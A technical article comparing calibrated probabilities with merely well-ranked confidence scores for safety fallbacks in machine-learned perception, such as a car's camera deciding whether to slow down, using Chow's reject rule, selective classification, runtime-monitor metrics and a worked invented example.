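# Whether safety logic needs calibrated probabilities or only well-ranked confidence scores

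## Scores, thresholds and the cost of a wrong decision

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learned component attaches to its output, higher when the output is more likely to be right. Safety logic, the part of a system that keeps a wrong output from doing harm, often uses this score to decide whether the system acts on the output. If the score drops too low, the system switches to a fallback such as braking, handing control to a person or declining to answer, which is safer but has drawbacks.

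In a car with a forward camera, a neural network processes each frame and might output "path clear" with a score of 0.9995. The car can accept this output and keep its speed, or slow down. If it accepts a wrong output, it may hit someone. If it slows down too often, the passengers lose time and another vehicle will eventually hit it from behind.

Engineers disagree about whether the 0.9995 has to be a true probability. Some say the score only has to be lower for risky frames than for safe ones, since anyone with labelled recordings can then search for the cut-off that works best. Others say it has to be a true probability, so that about five of every ten thousand frames with this score really do have something in the way. They accept that a single switch may not need this, but argue that other parts of the car will combine the number with other scores, compare it over time, or enter it into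 a risk budget (a numerical limit on the rate of dangerous failures, divided among the parts of a system).

In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, here a car that keeps its speed towards a person. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's standard ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A safety mechanism detects a fault while the system is running and reacts before the fault does damage. In this example, it compares the score with a threshold and slows the car. Diagnostic coverage, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* quotes the standard, is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control.

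The standard's last definition was written for hardware. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, apply it to neural networks by asking how many of the network's faults the score catches and how many it misses. They want engineers to name the fault narrowly, as "false negative for a pedestrian" rather than "false negative". They also point out that only a whole system is safe or unsafe, so no score makes a network safe by itself.

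### Ranking and calibration

The ranking is the order in which the scores place cases, from riskiest to safest, regardless of the numbers themselves. Scores are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a score of 0.9995 is read as a probability, the stated chance of error is 0.0005, and a calibrated component gets 0.05% of the frames with that score wrong. It gets 1% of frames wrong when the stated risk is 1%.

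A component can rank frames well by risk without being calibrated. Dividing all of a calibrated component's stated error probabilities by ten keeps the frames in the same order, but frames stated at 0.1% now go wrong 1% of the time. Any strictly increasing change to the scores preserves their order. Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* (2022), an interactive explainer, illustrates this with a rain forecaster. Squaring both its scores and the threshold leaves every yes-or-no forecast the same but changes the calibration.

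Conversely, a score can be calibrated but useless for deciding which frames to accept. Suppose a component gets one frame in 500 wrong and reports an error probability of 0.2% for every frame. Its calibration is perfect, but any threshold either accepts all the frames or rejects all of them. Google PAIR gives the example of a place where it rains on half the days. A constant forecast of 50% there is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

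With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the class with the highest score; class-wise calibration, which applies to each class's probability separately; and multiclass calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Confidence calibration is the relevant kind here because the question is whether to trust the one output the network has produced, "path clear".

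Why would a score between 0 and 1 fail to be a probability? The network computes a raw number $a_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive ones that sum to one:

$$v_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

The largest of the $v_c$ usually serves as the score. It has the form of a probability, but nothing in the arithmetic ties it to a frequency. Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute the usual error, overconfidence, to the training labels. Each label puts all the probability on the correct class and none on the others, so training pushes the network towards extreme outputs. This tendency is not universal. Lane also reports work by Minderer and colleagues in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

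Three measures recur throughout the literature.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong output has a higher stated risk than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.
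- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting an error as 1 and a correct output as 0.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all the risks by ten leaves it unchanged. ECE measures calibration, and the constant forecaster gets a perfect zero. The Brier score combines the two, and Lane gives its standard decomposition as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the error rates at different scores differ from the overall rate, so higher is better, and the constant forecaster has none. Uncertainty depends only on how common errors are, so changing the scores doesn't affect it.

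### Chow's rule

None of these measures includes the cost of a wrong decision. The rule that adds it comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could identify a character or reject it for a rescan or a manual check. In a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of IBM looked for the best tradeoff between errors and rejects.

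In terms of the car, let $p$ be the probability that "path clear" is wrong for the frame at hand. An accepted error costs $C_M$, any fallback costs $C_F$, and a correct acceptance costs nothing. Accepting the output then has an expected cost of $p \times C_M$, while slowing down costs $C_F$ for certain. Slowing down is cheaper when $p \times C_M > C_F$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The ratio on the right is the cost threshold, which depends only on the costs. At least in this model, the decision on one frame doesn't affect the cost of the others, so choosing the lower-cost option for each frame also minimizes the total. At exact equality, both options have the same cost.

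The same rule applies outside driving. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probabilities, uses it to decide whether to release an answer or send it for review. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, review is worthwhile when it costs 0.20 of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 0.40. According to the paper, even knowing the true probability doesn't reduce the cost to zero, because the outcome of the individual case remains unknown.

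Chow also allows for a cost of correct recognition. The threshold is then $(C_R - C_C)/(C_E - C_C)$, where $C_R$, $C_C$ and $C_E$ are the costs of a reject, a correct recognition and an error. The derivation assumes that all errors have the same cost and all rejects have the same cost. In traffic these costs vary, since braking in front of a lorry is more dangerous than braking on an empty road. The comparison of $p \times C_M$ with $C_F$ still holds for a single frame, but it has to use that frame's costs, so each frame has its own threshold.

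For a fixed pair of costs, the average cost per frame of a decision rule is

$$\text{expected cost} = C_F \times (\text{share of fallbacks}) + C_M \times (\text{share of accepted errors})$$

Both shares are fractions of all frames, whereas much of the literature reports errors as a share of accepted frames only. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) uses the two standard quantities: coverage, the share of cases in which the system accepts the output, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those accepted cases when all errors count equally. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the share of accepted errors in the formula.

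Chow's paper illustrates the trade-off between errors and rejections with two equally common classes of pattern. Each pattern is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 0.5 and 2.5 for class 2. The class is uncertain only between 0.5 and 1, where three eighths of all patterns fall. A third of those belong to class 2, so the best guess, class 1, is wrong a third of the time. With a threshold above one third, the machine accepts everything and gets one eighth of all patterns wrong. With a threshold below one third, it rejects the uncertain three eighths and makes no errors, but two of every three rejected patterns would have been classified correctly. More generally, Chow showed that the threshold equals the rate at which the last rejections prevent errors. At a threshold of 0.001, the last thousand rejections prevent one error.

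Chow also showed that, under the optimal rule, the reject rates across all thresholds determine the error rate. One can run the machine on unlabelled characters, count the rejects at each threshold, and integrate to get the error rate without anyone checking the characters. This works because a true error probability is the long-run frequency of errors, and it fails if the probabilities are wrong.

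Some designers cannot name the costs, for instance because errors cause injuries, fallbacks cause delays, and nobody will express both in one unit. A designer can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a floor on coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's: the system accepts a case if its true risk is below a threshold, falls back if it is above, and, if necessary, chooses at random with a fixed probability when the risk is exactly at the threshold. The threshold is no longer $C_F/C_M$ but depends on the chosen limit and on how risk is distributed over the cases. It generally differs from the ceiling on selective risk, because very safe cases lower the average and leave room for cases riskier than the ceiling.

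All of this takes $p$ as known, but a real system has only a stated error probability. The simplest approach, the plug-in rule, compares that number directly with the cost threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. But Chow's rule uses $p$ only to decide which side of a threshold a case falls on, which requires much less than knowing $p$. Franc and colleagues therefore define a "proper uncertainty score" as any score, whether or not it is a probability, that ranks cases in the same order as their true risk.

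### A running example

The table describes an invented test drive. The camera component has output "path clear" for 100,000 frames, and its scores fall into five bands. An error is a frame with something in the way after all. An accepted error costs 1,000 units and a fallback costs 1, so the cost threshold is 0.001. (Hitting a pedestrian is surely worse than a thousand needless slow-downs. The mild ratio keeps the numbers readable.)

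| Band | Frames | Errors | True error rate | Stated error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| B | 25,000 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| C | 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| D | 4,000 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| E | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The true error rate and the stated error probability both rise at every step from band A to band E, so the bands are ranked perfectly. But every band is overconfident, by a factor that ranges from a little under 7 in band C to 12.5 in band D. Multiplying the stated probabilities by the number of frames gives about 18 expected errors, while the test drive had 176. Chow's method of counting errors without labels would also give about 18 if applied to the stated probabilities.

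The standard measures make this component look rather good. Its AUROC is 0.94. The bands are perfectly ranked, but the AUROC is below 1 because even the safest band contains a few errors, which reordering the bands cannot separate from the correct frames in the same band. The ECE is 0.0016, which looks like excellent calibration on a scale from 0 to 1, but Lane warns that when the probabilities are tiny, a tenfold understatement of the risk still produces a tiny ECE. The Brier score is 0.00174. A component that assigned the average error rate of 0.00176 to every frame would score 0.00176, and one with the same five bands and the correct rates would score 0.00166. All three scores round to 0.002.

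The table allows only six threshold positions, from no fallback to fallback on every frame. Suppose the car slows down for bands D and E. It accepts 95,000 frames, so coverage is 95%, and 36 errors get through, for a selective risk of about 0.0004. This average is well below the error rate of 0.002 in band C, the riskiest band the car accepts. The fallback catches 140 of the 176 errors, a diagnostic coverage of about 80% if one applies the hardware term here. Slowing down for band C as well would raise diagnostic coverage but lower the other kind of coverage, the share of frames accepted.

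A car that never slows down incurs a loss of 176,000 units from all 176 errors, or 1.76 per frame. A car that slows down for every frame incurs a loss of 100,000 units, or 1 per frame, and doesn't need a score.

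## The case that a well-ranked score and a tuned threshold are enough

### Counting the faults a threshold catches

Aravantinos and Schlicht judge a neural network's confidence score the way engineers judge a hardware self-test, by how often it finds a fault and how often it misses one. "Faults are boolean", they write, meaning that the network has either overlooked the pedestrian or it hasn't, and a number between 0 and 1 is only a tool for telling which. On this view, an engineer needs to know how many faults the score catches at the threshold in use, not whether a score of 0.9995 corresponds to 9,995 correct outputs in 10,000.

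Aravantinos and Schlicht think counting caught faults on a test set is the most promising direction, partly because uncertainty values are hard to check directly. Suppose two classifiers recognise the same pedestrian but attach different uncertainties to the result. The recording has no label for uncertainty, so nobody can look up which one is right. Repeating the experiment and counting outcomes doesn't help, because a network gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. Some methods run many variants of the network and measure how much they disagree, but this only checks the networks against each other. Counting caught faults avoids these problems.

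The difficulty of checking calibration is a poor reason to skip calibration. It can't be checked on a single frame, but anyone with labels can take a large group of frames with similar scores and compare the stated error probability with the observed rate, as the table in the running example does for five bands. Counting caught faults requires the same labels. The better reason to skip calibration is that a yes-or-no decision does not use the exact number. Aravantinos and Schlicht make this claim only for detecting faults. They leave open how to use uncertainty in a voter, a component that arbitrates between contradictory outputs.

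Researchers who build runtime monitors, which watch a network in operation and reject suspect outputs, already count in this way. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for these monitors, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a monitor for cars. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines the measures as shares of all images. Safety gain is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output. Residual hazard is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output. Availability cost is the share where the network is right but the monitor rejects the output.

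Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small object detector that finds the runway during aircraft landing. The detector got 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images wrong. The images showed 79 runways, none of them in its training data. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach cone. Another compared simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checked whether the detector's internal values fell inside boxes drawn around the values from correct training detections. Together they reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, a safety gain of 0.097, but the availability cost was 0.311.

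These shares are all one needs to compute the expected cost:

$$\text{expected cost} = C_F \times (\text{safety gain} + \text{availability cost}) + C_M \times \text{residual hazard}$$

The three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images. Using them is better than having no monitor if an accepted error is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a fallback. But if it is more than about 5.6 times as bad, rejecting every image is better still. The ratio for real landings surely lies outside this narrow range. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

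The study shows how to judge a monitor without probabilities, but it is not evidence that a tuned confidence threshold works well, because none of its monitors thresholds a confidence score. The researchers did tune a confidence threshold for the detector itself, which discards detections scoring below 0.695. A closer example is *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), where the score is the distance between a network's internal summary of the current scene and that of a target scene. The threshold is set from labelled recordings, either to best balance misses against false alarms or to guarantee a chosen detection rate. The method doesn't require the distance to be a probability.

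### Solving the running example

The test drive has only six possible thresholds, so one can simply try them all.

| Bands with fallback | Fallbacks | Accepted errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 176 | 176,000 |
| E | 1,000 | 76 | 77,000 |
| D, E | 5,000 | 36 | 41,000 |
| C, D, E | 15,000 | 16 | 31,000 |
| B, C, D, E | 40,000 | 6 | 46,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Under the plug-in rule, the car slows down only for band E, whose stated error probability of 0.01 is above the loss-based threshold of 0.001. It keeps its speed for band D, whose stated probability is 0.0008, although one in a hundred of these frames has something in the way. The total loss is 77,000. An engineer who uses the same badly calibrated score, but ignores the stated probabilities and picks the row with the lowest total loss, slows the car for bands C, D and E, which reduces the total loss to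 31,000.

Where do the extra 46,000 units come from? Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for the regret that miscalibration causes. Let $c(p)$ be the calibration curve, here the observed error rate among frames with stated error probability $p$. With the costs of the running example, their Proposition 3.2 becomes

$$\text{regret per frame} = C_M \left| c(p) - \frac{C_F}{C_M} \right|$$

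for frames where the rule decides differently than it would with the observed error rate, and zero for all others. The plug-in rule decides differently in bands C and D. In band C, the regret is $1{,}000 \times (0.002 - 0.001) = 1$ unit per frame, or 10,000 units for the band. In band D it is 9 units per frame, or 36,000. These add up to the 46,000. The stated probability in band E is also wrong, by a factor of ten, but this costs nothing because both 0.01 and 0.1 are above the cost threshold.

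Proposition 3.3 shows that if the calibration curve never decreases, meaning that frames with a higher stated risk never have a lower observed error rate, some threshold on the uncorrected score removes all the regret from miscalibration. That threshold is the score at which the curve reaches the cost threshold. In the example, the observed error rate is 0.0004 in band B and 0.002 in band C, so the curve crosses the cost threshold of 0.001 between them. The stated probabilities in those bands are 0.00005 and 0.0003, and any cut-off between the two gives the 31,000.

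Recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the observed rate, leads to the same place. The plug-in rule would then fall back on C, D and E without any tuning. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that no rule that sees only the score can do better than this. (A rule that also looked at the image might, because frames with the same score can differ in their true risk.)

They say the two remedies take equal effort, since both require an estimate of the calibrated probabilities. They are right that tuning requires some estimation, but they slightly overstate how much. To choose the row with 31,000, the engineer only has to know whether each band's error rate is above or below 0.001. The threshold would be the same whether band A's error rate was 0.0001 or 0.00001.

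### Why the order is enough

Franc and colleagues also prove that designers who don't know the costs, and instead set a ceiling on selective risk or a floor on coverage, need the same kind of rule.

Suppose a system accepts some frames and rejects an equal number of safer ones. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and reduces the number of accepted errors. So if all errors are equally bad and all fallbacks are equally bad, the system should accept the safest frames first, and the designer's goal determines only where it stops.

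Suppose one designer in the running example allows a selective risk of at most 0.0003. Accepting bands A and B gives 16 errors in 85,000 frames, or about 0.00019, which is below the limit. Accepting all of band C as well gives 36 errors in 95,000 frames, or about 0.00038, which is above it. To cover as many frames as possible within the limit, the designer accepts A, B and a random 56% of the frames in C, for a coverage of about 90.6%. Another designer requires a coverage of at least 90% and wants the fewest errors. This designer accepts A, B and a random half of C, for a selective risk of about 0.00029. Both accept bands in the same order as the designer who minimized cost, and all three use the stated probabilities only for that order.

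(Choosing at random whether to brake may sound odd. It comes from the coarse bands, and with a finer score there are rarely enough ties for it to matter.)

A network's softmax score is not guaranteed to rank cases by their true risk. Franc and colleagues therefore propose two algorithms that learn a proper uncertainty score from labelled examples for any existing classifier, and prove that both converge on such a score as the data grow. They apply the algorithms to classification and to tasks where errors differ in size or the output has many parts.

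### When the ranking is imperfect

Real scores rank some cases in the wrong order. In *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013) limit how much these errors can worsen classification after the threshold is tuned. They use regret transfer bounds, which limit the regret on one task in terms of the regret on another.

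Their cost parameter $c$ is the cost threshold. A needless fallback costs $c$ and a missed error costs $1-c$. In the running example $c = 0.001$, and multiplying a regret on their scale by 1,000 gives units per frame.

Their Theorem 1, which they take from earlier work, concerns probabilities. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true error probability of case $x$ and $\hat\eta(x)$ the stated one. If the system falls back whenever $\hat\eta(x)$ exceeds $c$, then

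$$\text{regret}_c \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|\hat\eta(x) - \eta(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{regret}_{\text{sq}}}$$

where $\text{regret}_{\text{sq}}$ is the excess of the Brier score over the best possible one. Narasimhan and Agarwal call this a strong transfer. Someone who has good probabilities can apply them at any cost threshold without collecting further data.

A ranking gives only a weak transfer. Nothing in the ranking alone can tell a designer where to cut, since rescaled scores keep their order but need a different threshold. Theorem 4 assumes that somebody has found the best threshold for the true distribution of cases. Then

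$$\text{regret}_c \;\le\; \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,\text{regret}_{\text{rank}}}$$

Here $p$ is the overall share of errors and the ranking regret is the AUROC of the best possible order minus that of the actual score. With a perfect order, the regret is zero. In practice the threshold has to come from $n$ labelled cases. One sorts them by score and tries at most $n+1$ cut-offs. Theorem 6 covers this situation and adds a term for bad luck in the sample, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$

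$$\text{regret}_c \;\le\; \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,\text{regret}_{\text{rank}}} + \sqrt{\frac{32\,\big(2(\ln 2n + 1) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\big)}{n}}$$

As the data grow and the ranking improves, both terms go to zero. This is a theoretical justification for ranking first and tuning the threshold later, even when the costs become known only after training.

For a car, however, this bound is too loose to be useful unless the ranking is almost perfect. In the running example, $p = 0.00176$. Suppose the ranking regret is only 0.01, meaning the AUROC is 0.01 below the best possible. Theorem 4 then limits the regret to about 0.006, or 6 units per frame. But slowing down for every frame, which ignores the camera entirely, has a loss of only about 0.001 on the same scale, so it is never more than 1 unit per frame worse than the best rule. The ranking regret has to fall below about 0.0003 before Theorem 4 gives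 a tighter limit than that.

The sampling term is even worse. With 100,000 labelled frames and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.10, a hundred times the loss from always falling back. Reducing it to 0.001 would take roughly 1.6 billion labelled frames.

Theorem 1 has the same problem, so this gives little support to the people who want probabilities. In the running example, the average gap between stated and true probability is the ECE of 0.0016, which allows a regret of 1.6 units per frame, again more than the cost of always slowing down. The actual regret of the plug-in rule is 0.46. Both bounds must cover the worst case, in which every misplaced frame lands on the wrong side of the threshold, so they guarantee almost nothing when errors are rare and expensive. The theorems show that the approach works with enough data, but a safety case for a particular car needs a measurement on that car.

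### Certifying a threshold on labelled data

Tuning a threshold on a small sample can easily go wrong. Suppose the engineers had labelled only 10,000 frames, with the error rates in the table. Band C would then contain about 1,000 frames with two errors on average, and falling back on those frames reduces the total loss if they contain more than one error. About 14% of such samples would have no errors in band C. The threshold with the lowest loss on one of those samples will almost always accept band C, which adds 10,000 units of loss for every 100,000 frames driven. With 100,000 labelled frames, the chance that band C looks safe enough to accept falls to about half a percent.

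*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies systems that combine several documents to answer a question and should abstain if they are likely to be wrong. With a simple tuned threshold, the error rate on the test half exceeded its target in most random splits of the data. The paper therefore switches to a method from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) that accounts for sampling uncertainty when choosing the threshold.

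Geifman and El-Yaniv want a ceiling on selective risk because they doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful cost to disengaging an autopilot. Their method takes a trained network, any confidence score, a target error rate $r^*$, a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and $m$ labelled examples.

1. Sort the examples by score and use the score of the middle one as a trial threshold.
2. Count the $n$ examples above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them.
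3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ examples would occur with probability only $\delta'$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it. Repeat on the remaining half of the range, for about $\log_2 m$ rounds in all.

$b$ is an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the true risk were higher than $b$, a sample with so few errors would be very unlikely. The search tries several thresholds, and any of them could produce few errors by chance, so the method sets $\delta'$ to $\delta$ divided by the number of rounds. The probability that the true risk exceeds the bound at one or more of the thresholds tried is then at most $\delta$.

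This approach does not require the score to be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the largest softmax output as their score. They acknowledge that some researchers object to treating it as a probability, but say that for their purposes it only has to give a coherent ranking.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it, with $\delta = 0.001$. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. For a target error of 2%, the network VGG-16 answered 53.5% of the test images and got 1.8% of those wrong. The newer ResNet-50 answered about 59% and got 1.9% wrong. For a target of 5%, VGG-16 answered 83% and ResNet-50 answered 88%. Across all 26 ImageNet runs, including those that counted only the top guess, the test error stayed below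 the bound.

Both networks are long out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the network or on a good ranking. A bad ranking lowers coverage instead. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on how much the same network's output varies when random units are switched off. When 60% of the images were accepted, the network's best guess was wrong on more than 20% of the accepted images with this score, compared with 10% with softmax. To get the error rate down to 10% with this score, a designer would have had to reject many more images. If the ranking is bad enough, the method may not reach the target at all.

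In the car example, the engineers fix the threshold between bands B and C, record a new drive and again find 16 errors in 85,000 accepted frames, an observed selective risk of 0.00019. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.00029. If they had searched for the threshold on the same 100,000 frames, the correction for 17 rounds would raise the bound to about 0.00036.

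The bound also limits the total loss. At an error rate of 0.00029, the 85,000 accepted frames would contain about 24 errors, and adding the 15,000 fallbacks gives a loss of about 39,000. That is worse than the 31,000 observed but half the loss of the plug-in rule. The engineers get this limit from counting alone, and unlike the regret bounds, it is small enough to be useful.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance how much labelled data such a certificate needs for systems that act only on high scores. Suppose the error rate must be at most 10% and is really 5%. An 80% chance of obtaining a certificate at the 95% level then takes 179 accepted examples. If the limit has to hold separately for fifty groups, such as fifty kinds of request, each group needs 450. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more than the number of groups.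 With fifty groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 examples. The makers of a car whose true risk is just under its limit might therefore have no realistic way of showing that it is safe enough.

### What the argument assumes

The tuned threshold was best for one decision and one weighting of missed pedestrians against fallbacks. If a missed pedestrian is treated as 5,000 times as bad as a fallback instead of 1,000 times, the probability at which the fallback should trigger falls to 0.0002. Band B should then trigger it too, but the engineers have to go back to their labelled frames to find this out. A second function that uses the same score but weighs its errors differently needs its own threshold search.

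Using the threshold also means assuming that deployment resembles the validation drive. Priye and colleagues list four things that must be fixed before anyone draws the certification sample: the score function, the division into groups, the order in which thresholds will be tried, and the distribution of cases. Engineers control the first three, but weather and traffic can change the distribution, and the certificate then no longer applies.

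Finally, the ranking has to be right near the threshold, and AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is a poor check on this. Suppose the camera component swaps the scores of bands A and B. The AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.91, but the lowest total cost remains 31,000 because the car accepts both bands anyway. If instead 1,000 frames from band D, with 10 errors among them, get the scores of band A, the AUROC again falls to about 0.91. But the lowest total cost rises to 40,000, because the car accepts those 1,000 frames and no threshold can separate them from the safe frames with the same scores. Proposition 3.3 requires a calibration curve that never decreases, but for a single decision the curve only has to cross the cost threshold once and stay above it.

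*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses a measure better suited to this. At a chosen coverage, say 85%, the measure compares accuracy on the accepted cases with accuracy on the 85% of cases that are truly most reliable. The difference is the ranking error at that coverage. It stays at zero if the score mixes up A and B, but rises above zero if the score places part of D among the safe frames. Ranking error is harder to measure on real data than AUROC, since nobody knows which cases are truly the most reliable.

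People who work with calibrated scores reply to this argument that tuning a threshold is already a form of calibration. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) make this point in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, which concerns systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. They say that choosing the cut-off with the lowest weighted error on labelled data is equivalent to fitting a calibration function and applying the threshold implied by the error weights to its output. The only advantage they see in tuning the cut-off directly is that it seems simpler. The disadvantage they see is that the tuned cut-off is fixed, while a threshold on calibrated scores can be adjusted when the error weights change. They concede that calibration also comes with no guarantee on unseen data.

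The equivalence holds at only one point of the calibration curve. After tuning, the engineers in the running example know that the true error rate passes 0.001 somewhere between reported probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.0003. The component's other reported probabilities are as wrong as before, but the engineers have no reason to correct them for this one switch.

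## The case that safety decisions need calibrated probabilities

Suppose the car in the running example leaves town for a motorway. A collision at that speed does more harm, so the engineers raise the cost of an accepted error from 1,000 to 5,000 units. Later the car drives slowly through a car park, where an accepted error costs 50. A fallback still costs 1. The camera component hasn't changed, and to keep the sums simple, the frames fall into the five bands in the same proportions as before.

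| Place | Cost of an accepted error | Cost threshold | Total cost with fallback on C, D, E | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 95,000 | 70,000 (fallback on B to E) |
| Town | 1,000 | 0.001 | 31,000 | 31,000 (fallback on C to E) |
| Car park | 50 | 0.02 | 15,800 | 4,800 (fallback on E only) |

On the motorway, the cut-off tuned in town produces a loss 25,000 units above the minimum because the car keeps its speed for band B. In the car park, its loss is more than three times the minimum, and a car with no fallback would do better, at 8,800 units. One drive in each place gives a total loss of 141,800 units with the town cut-off and 105,800 with the best cut-off for each place. No other single cut-off brings the total below 141,800.

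A tuned threshold works only for the decision it was tuned for. With the true error rates of the five bands, the engineers can make all three decisions here by comparing the rates with 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.02, and they could use the same rates for a fourth just as easily. Being able to reuse the rates is the core of the case for calibration, and the practical side of what Narasimhan and Agarwal call a strong transfer. The component's own stated probabilities are not a substitute for the true rates. Using them leads to losses of 95,000 on the motorway, 77,000 in town and 8,800 in the car park, where no stated probability reaches 0.02 and the car never slows down.

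### Why calibrated probabilities work for any costs

If the scores are calibrated, a share $q$ of the frames with stated error probability $q$ really does go wrong, so accepting these frames gives an average loss of $q \times C_M$ per frame. The car can compute this average correctly before it knows any outcome. The same is true for any other action and any other losses, because an action's average loss over these frames depends only on how often the error occurs. Choosing the action with the lowest computed loss therefore minimizes the actual average loss, at least among rules that see only the score.

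Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves this for any number of outcomes and actions. The guarantee holds on average over the cases, not for each case. It also holds for the constant forecaster from the first section, whose forecast is the best guide for someone with no other information.

Calibrated probabilities also let people predict the total loss from their decisions. The raw stated probabilities predict that the plug-in rule in town will let about 8 errors through, for a total loss of 9,050, but the actual loss is 77,000. With recalibrated probabilities, the predicted and actual losses are both 31,000. Accurate predictions matter most where nobody checks the outcomes afterwards. If a car wrongly reports a clear path but happens to miss the obstacle, the error may go unnoticed.

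*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds a definition from these two benefits. It considers a set of decision makers, each with their own table of costs. A predictor is decision-calibrated for this set if the loss computed from its predictions equals the true average loss, for every cost table in the set and every decision rule that would be best under one of those tables. Nobody in the set can then do better by using a rule meant for someone else's costs.

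Their Theorem 1 applies to the choice between accepting a prediction and falling back. Let a right answer have a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $\beta$, where $\beta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A predictor is decision-calibrated for all of these losses if and only if it has confidence calibration, the kind that concerns only the top answer. Here $\beta$ is the cost threshold $C_F/C_M$. Anyone who wants to make this choice at every possible cost ratio, and to know the resulting loss in advance, therefore needs confidence calibration, which the other camp says is unnecessary. A much weaker property is enough for a single cost ratio.

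A car that brakes for a pedestrian but drives over a plastic bag needs to know more than whether its top answer is right. Full calibration of all the class probabilities would cover every such decision, but checking it can take data that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues instead limit the number of actions. Their algorithm finds the decision rule under which predictions and outcomes differ most, corrects the predictions by the average error among the cases assigned to each action, and repeats. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes.

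They tested this on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with a network that was about 90% accurate. In one example, a hospital decides whether to treat. Its true loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied before recalibration, and the two almost matched afterwards. In a larger test with 500 randomly drawn cost tables and three actions, about five rounds of correction closed most of the gap between predicted and true loss, but the true loss fell only slightly. On this data, calibration mainly helped decision makers predict their losses and rarely led them to a much better choice.

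### Relabelling one's decisions

Another test of a set of probabilities is whether people who relied on them would have done better by systematically acting differently. Suppose an accepted error costs 3,200 units. The cost threshold is then 0.0003125, just above the stated probability for band C. A car that acts on the stated probabilities keeps its speed for bands A, B and C, and the 36 errors in those 95,000 frames cost 115,200 units. If it had instead slowed down whenever the stated probability was below the threshold, the same frames would have cost 95,000 units.

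With calibrated probabilities this can't happen. Every band in which the car keeps its speed has a true error rate at or below the threshold for slowing down, so the average over those bands does too, and slowing down for all of them can't reduce the expected loss. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the bands in which it slows down. The possible gain from relabelling is called swap regret. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, cite Foster and Vohra's result that predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever their loss function.

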